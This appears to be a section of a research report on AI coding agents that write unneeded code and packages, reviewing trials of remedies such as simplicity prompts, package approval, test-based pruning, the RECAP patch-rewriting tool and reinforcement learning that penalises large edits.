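Counts of known vulnerabilities make libraries look worse than custom code because public databases list flaws in published packages, not in code written for a single project. If an agent copies a flawed 50-line function into a project instead of installing the package it came from, the flaw remains but isn't included in the project's count. The project's developers also won't be notified when someone discovers the flaw and fixes it in the package. However, a flaw in a popular package can expose thousands of projects to attack, while a flaw in custom code usually exposes only one.

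None of these studies compared agents' custom login systems with ones they built on a library. Such a comparison would be useful, since Amplifying's figures suggest that newer Claude models write more custom code. A custom login system can still use libraries for the riskiest parts, as some of Claude Code's did. But a library can't include rules specific to one project, such as which region's invoices a particular clerk may see, so the project has to supply those itself.

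The potential damage from a mistake matters more than the number of packages. On the billing site, replacing the misspellings library with a plain text filter is low-risk, because a bug can only show users the wrong selection of their own invoices. A bug in a replacement for the password library could expose every customer's account.

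## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to reduce overbuilding before an agent starts a task, while it works, after it finishes, or when they train the next model. A useful trial measures both how much unneeded code a remedy removes and how often it breaks working code, because a remedy that makes patches smaller can also make them fail.

### Instructions to keep it simple

The simplest remedy is a written instruction. For users who find that Claude overengineers, Anthropic's general prompting guide offers an instruction to change only what the user requested or what is clearly necessary. Under this instruction, a bug fix should not include tidying the surrounding code, and a simple feature should not have extra settings. The model should not write a helper for something the program does once, handle errors that cannot happen, or design for hypothetical future needs. It should validate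 data only where users or outside services send it into the system.

That last rule would still require a permission check in the overbuilt invoice search, because the company number comes from the user's browser. But the passage doesn't mention packages or server calls, so an agent would have to work out that the general advice covers them.

Anthropic has adapted this wording for newer models. For Claude Fable 5, it adds that the model should not use feature flags or compatibility code when it can change the existing code. For Claude Opus 5, it suggests telling the model to mention a better approach in one sentence, then carry on with the task as the user described it. The guides contain no test results for these passages, although Anthropic reports that a similar instruction substantially reduced the extras Fable 5.1 added.

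Independent trials have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues tested two prompts in their experiment with planted bugs. One only asked the model to fix and complete a function, and the other also asked it to keep as much of the original code as possible. The extra instruction cut the average excess, the part of the edit beyond the smallest fix, from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. Excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting. It fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 at high effort, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

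Luo and colleagues concluded from their study of 28 systems that asking for a minimal patch hardly reduces its size on whole projects. The difference in tasks may explain this. When a function has one wrong token, "keep the original code" almost describes the answer. In a whole project, the agent first has to find the fault, and new tests and scripts account for much of the patch's length. An instruction to preserve existing code doesn't forbid adding them.

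### Instructions over repeated changes

Orlanski and colleagues tested two longer prompts against a baseline on programs that agents extend in stages. The baseline told the agent only to solve the specification and keep track of its packages. The "anti-slop" prompt added a list of things to minimise, including abnormal defensive checks, trivial wrappers, variables used only once and large numbers of helper functions. It also banned "god functions", which handle too many tasks. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy the code.

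| Model | Prompt | Stages passed (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
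| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made every model's code less verbose, with fewer duplicated or wasteful lines, and less eroded, with less of its complexity in already complex functions. Erosion fell by more than half with GPT-5.5, but the model fully passed only 18 of the 196 stages with this prompt, compared with 29 at baseline. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%.

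The loss of correctness is less certain than the gain in tidiness. GPT-5.3 Codex passed as many stages with the anti-slop prompt as without it. When only the current stage's tests counted, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with it (25.5% against 23.5%), while GPT-5.5 did worse (24.0% against 28.1%). The published list has only one run for each combination of these models and prompts, so chance may explain part of the difference.

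The gain may also look larger than it is, because the prompt names some of the patterns that the verbosity score penalises. A model could avoid single-use variables and score better without making the program much easier to change.

Code quality still generally declined as the programs grew. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which ended with better code than it started with. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the decline. From the second stage on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which could discourage agents from reorganising code they had already written, such as the 14 nearly identical branches in the "forge" program.

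### Fewer rules

Adding instructions can introduce contradictions. When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", which came from different sources. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to reason about the conflict to do so.

This was one reason Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80%. Its example of the old, overly strict guidance includes a rule against one kind of overbuilding, creating planning documents the user had not asked for. Coding evaluations showed no loss after the cut, but Anthropic does not say whether they counted unneeded code. The models could therefore solve the tasks without the long list of rules, but their code may not have stayed as simple.

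A prompt can lose most of its rules and keep a short one about simplicity. The company's guide to Fable 5, one of the models with the reduced prompt, still recommends such a rule. Skills are sets of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The guide warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. A skill that promises simpler code is therefore worth testing by comparing results with and without it on the model in use.

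Anthropic recommends that a project's instruction file contain a brief description and a list of facts that an agent would not guess from the code. On the billing site, one useful line would be: "The products page searches on the server because there are 80,000 products." Because this line gives the reason for the pattern, an agent working on 300 invoices could see that the pattern doesn't apply. Nobody has tested such a line. It would also need to be kept up to date, because Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow an instruction file even when the code contradicts it.

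### Up-to-date guidance on browser features

Instructions to keep code simple don't help an agent that doesn't know the simple solution. Merz's colleague at Meta submitted JavaScript for a hover effect that a single CSS rule could have produced. Browsers keep gaining CSS features that can replace JavaScript, and much of the code that models learned from is older than those features.

Modern Web Guidance is an open-source project from the Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge teams. According to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, it installs a skill that tells the agent to search a set of expert-written guides before writing web code. The search runs on the developer's computer. The agent then loads the matching guide, which contains recommended code, common mistakes and alternatives for older browsers.

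The tutorial's author asked an agent for a tooltip, a small label that appears when the pointer is over a button. Without the guidance, the agent wrote JavaScript to handle the Escape key, touch input and clicks elsewhere on the page. With it, the agent used two HTML attributes and some CSS, and wrote no JavaScript of its own.

The second version was simpler to read but still relied on outside code. One of the two attributes works in Chrome only if the user turns on an experimental setting. Elsewhere it needs a polyfill, a script that imitates a missing browser feature, and the agent included one. The guidance had led the agent to replace handwritten code with a dependency, at least until browsers support the feature.

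The author also asked for notifications that fade out before they disappear. freeCodeCamp reports that, with the guidance, JavaScript no longer had to coordinate the animation. The guidance did improve the code, but less than described, because the printed code still waits for the fade to end before removing the notification and still has a timer in case the signal that the fade has ended never arrives.

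These are two demonstrations, with one printed result for each version. The tutorial also cites "early evals" in which the guidance improved adherence to modern best practices by 37 percentage points, but does not say who ran them or on which tasks. Following best practices also doesn't always mean writing less code, as the polyfill shows.

### Approval for new packages

A project can require a person to approve each new package. This is fairly easy to enforce, because installing a package for the product normally changes a file that lists packages, and an automatic check can block any patch that changes that file. An instruction to avoid new packages is weaker, since an agent may overlook it. Anthropic makes the same distinction about payments. It offers wording that tells Claude not to send money, but says this "doesn't enforce anything", so a person should approve each call to a tool that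 can send money.

An agent that asks for approval before adding a library interrupts the developer. These interruptions could be rare in established projects, where Twist and Zhang found that few agent pull requests add a dependency. In a new project the requests would be frequent, and a developer who receives ten in an hour may start approving them without reading them. It may work better to agree on the main libraries at the start and review only later additions.

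The reviewer should also see the packages that each new one brings with it, since these can far outnumber the ones the project lists.

A project that restricts packages also needs to review code the agent writes itself for passwords, encryption and similar tasks. An agent that cannot install a library may write its own version, which a check of package lists would miss. None of the trials described here tested an approval rule, so the argument for one is based on reasoning about the risks of dependencies.

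### Deleting code afterwards

Another approach is to let the agent finish and then remove the code that the patch doesn't need. The difficulty is identifying the unneeded blocks. Two measures describe how well a method does this: precision, the share of deleted blocks that were unneeded, and recall, the share of unneeded blocks that the method deleted.

Suppose a patch has ten blocks, four of them unneeded. A cautious method and an aggressive one might do this:

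| | Blocks deleted | Unneeded blocks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Aggressive | 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

The aggressive method removes more of the excess, but also deletes three blocks that the patch needs.

Goel and colleagues compared two methods of removing unnecessary code from successful patches on SWE-bench Verified. In the self-audit, they showed a model its own patch and the original issue, and asked it to justify every block and drop those it couldn't. For a few models, a closely related model did the audit. In test-based pruning, a program removed one block at a time, ran the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and left the block out if they all passed. Neither method used the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer would not have in ordinary work.

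| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Retested patches that still passed | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it deleted were needed. By these figures, it removed about 400 unneeded blocks and broke about 270 patches that had worked. The researchers could use it on only 37% of the patches, because the others either had no test command that they could run separately or did not pass it reliably.

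Pruning breaks patches when neither set of tests covers some necessary behaviour. In the earlier invented example of invoices without customer names, it would delete the fix to the spreadsheet export, because every test passes without that fix. It would work better in a project with thorough tests. With only the agent's own tests, precision fell to 39.6% and the share of patches that still passed fell to 86.6%.

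The self-audit was better at keeping useful extras. Among blocks that the benchmark's tests did not require, models deleted 40.5% of those that added behaviour absent from the developer's patch, but 14.7% of those that matched the patch. The audit still left almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. Karpathy's models cut their code drastically when he asked about a simpler approach, but he was asking them to rewrite the solution, while the audit could only delete parts of it.

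These precision figures depend on the researchers' stricter check, which treats the developer's patch as the standard. Of the 1,238 blocks that the self-audit dropped, 813 were unneeded by that standard, but only 203 had no detected effect on the program's behavior. A user might want some of the blocks that did affect it, so it may be safer for a tool to list the suspect blocks and let a developer decide than to delete them automatically.

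Stopping the agent earlier made little difference. In 3,035 runs, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Goel and colleagues rewound these runs to that moment and could grade 3,031 of the resulting patches. These patches had 2% fewer code blocks than the final versions (7,269 instead of 7,419), and necessity precision, the share of blocks the patch needs, rose from 0.700 to 0.710. The agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then. Later edits mainly changed tests, documentation and configuration, or cancelled each other out.

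### Rewriting the patch

Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP that can replace a complicated solution with a simpler one, which a method that only deletes blocks cannot do. It passes the problem description, the relevant code and the finished patch to a small language model, which writes a shorter version.

The researchers trained this model on 5,540 examples. Most came from real developer patches that a larger model had made worse by adding needless helpers, handling cases one by one or reimplementing built-in functions. The small model learned to recover the original. Some examples paired a patch with an identical copy, to teach the model to leave concise patches alone. A second round of training taught it to prefer the developer's patch to larger versions it had written. Without this second round, the model shortened patches too aggressively and broke some of them.

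RECAP refined patches from four repair systems. On average, the patches had 242% more changed lines than the developers' patches before refinement and 4% more afterwards. The number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose by up to 42. The alternatives tested, including prompting a model to shorten the patch, reduced that number by 49 to 217.

RECAP has the best reported combination of smaller patches and preserved correctness on whole-project repairs, but its headline figure measures patch size and doesn't show whether the removed code was unnecessary. Part of the reduction could come from removing tests that a maintainer would want to keep. RECAP also gives the system a second attempt at the problem, which may explain how it solved extra tasks. The small model learned from code repairs, so there is no evidence yet that it could recognise an overbuilt feature and, for example, replace a server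 search with a filter in the browser.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Training could make restraint a model's default, so that users would not have to ask for it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 4,141 functions with planted bugs. In reinforcement learning, the model tried to repair each function 16 times, and each attempt received a score:

```
repair passes the tests:  reward = 0.1 − excess
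repair fails the tests:   reward = −0.2
```

The smallest fix has an excess of 0 and scores 0.1. A working repair that rewrites much of the function, with an excess of 0.39, scores −0.29, which is worse than failing. A working repair scores the same as a failed one when its excess is 0.3.

They compared this with three methods that learn from examples. The table shows results on kinds of bug that did not appear in training and the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability.

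| Training method | Repairs that passed | Average excess | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the smallest possible fix | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Copy the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Learn to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

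A model trained to copy the smallest fixes passed 93.2% of the tasks with familiar bugs, but the skill did not carry over to new bugs. Of the three methods that still solved most tasks, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits and was the only one that did not harm general coding ability.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with a reward for correctness alone. Its average excess was 0.189, nearly four times that of the copy whose reward also penalised large edits, and it solved slightly fewer tasks (73.5%). This comes close to directly testing whether models overbuild because training rewards passing tests but not simplicity. The result shows that a penalty in the reward can change the habit, but not that rewarding correctness created it, because the model may have had it before this training began.

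The effect carried over to real bugs in Java, although all the training was in Python. The 4-billion-parameter model's average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its success rate hardly changed (7.4% before and 7.0% after). Because these success rates are so low, the result is weak evidence about the frontier models that developers use.

Zhu and colleagues cite two similar training methods from other groups. PAFT trains repair models to preserve existing code, and PRepair, like Zhu's method, includes the size of the edit in a reinforcement-learning reward. Luo and colleagues object that PRepair and similar methods train small models that work on single functions and perform worse than frontier models on whole projects.

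Extending this training to larger tasks is difficult because the reward depends on knowing the smallest fix. A researcher who has planted a bug can know this, but a new feature has no single smallest version. Goel and colleagues suggest instead training a model on recorded agent runs after deleting the blocks that tests don't need, but they have not tried it. A model trained this way might learn to leave out useful behaviour that the tests don't cover.

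Rewarding small edits could also make a codebase worse over time. Moving the repeated branches of the "forge" program into one shared function would have been a large edit with no effect that a test could detect. Training a model to keep every patch small could lead it to add a fifteenth branch instead.
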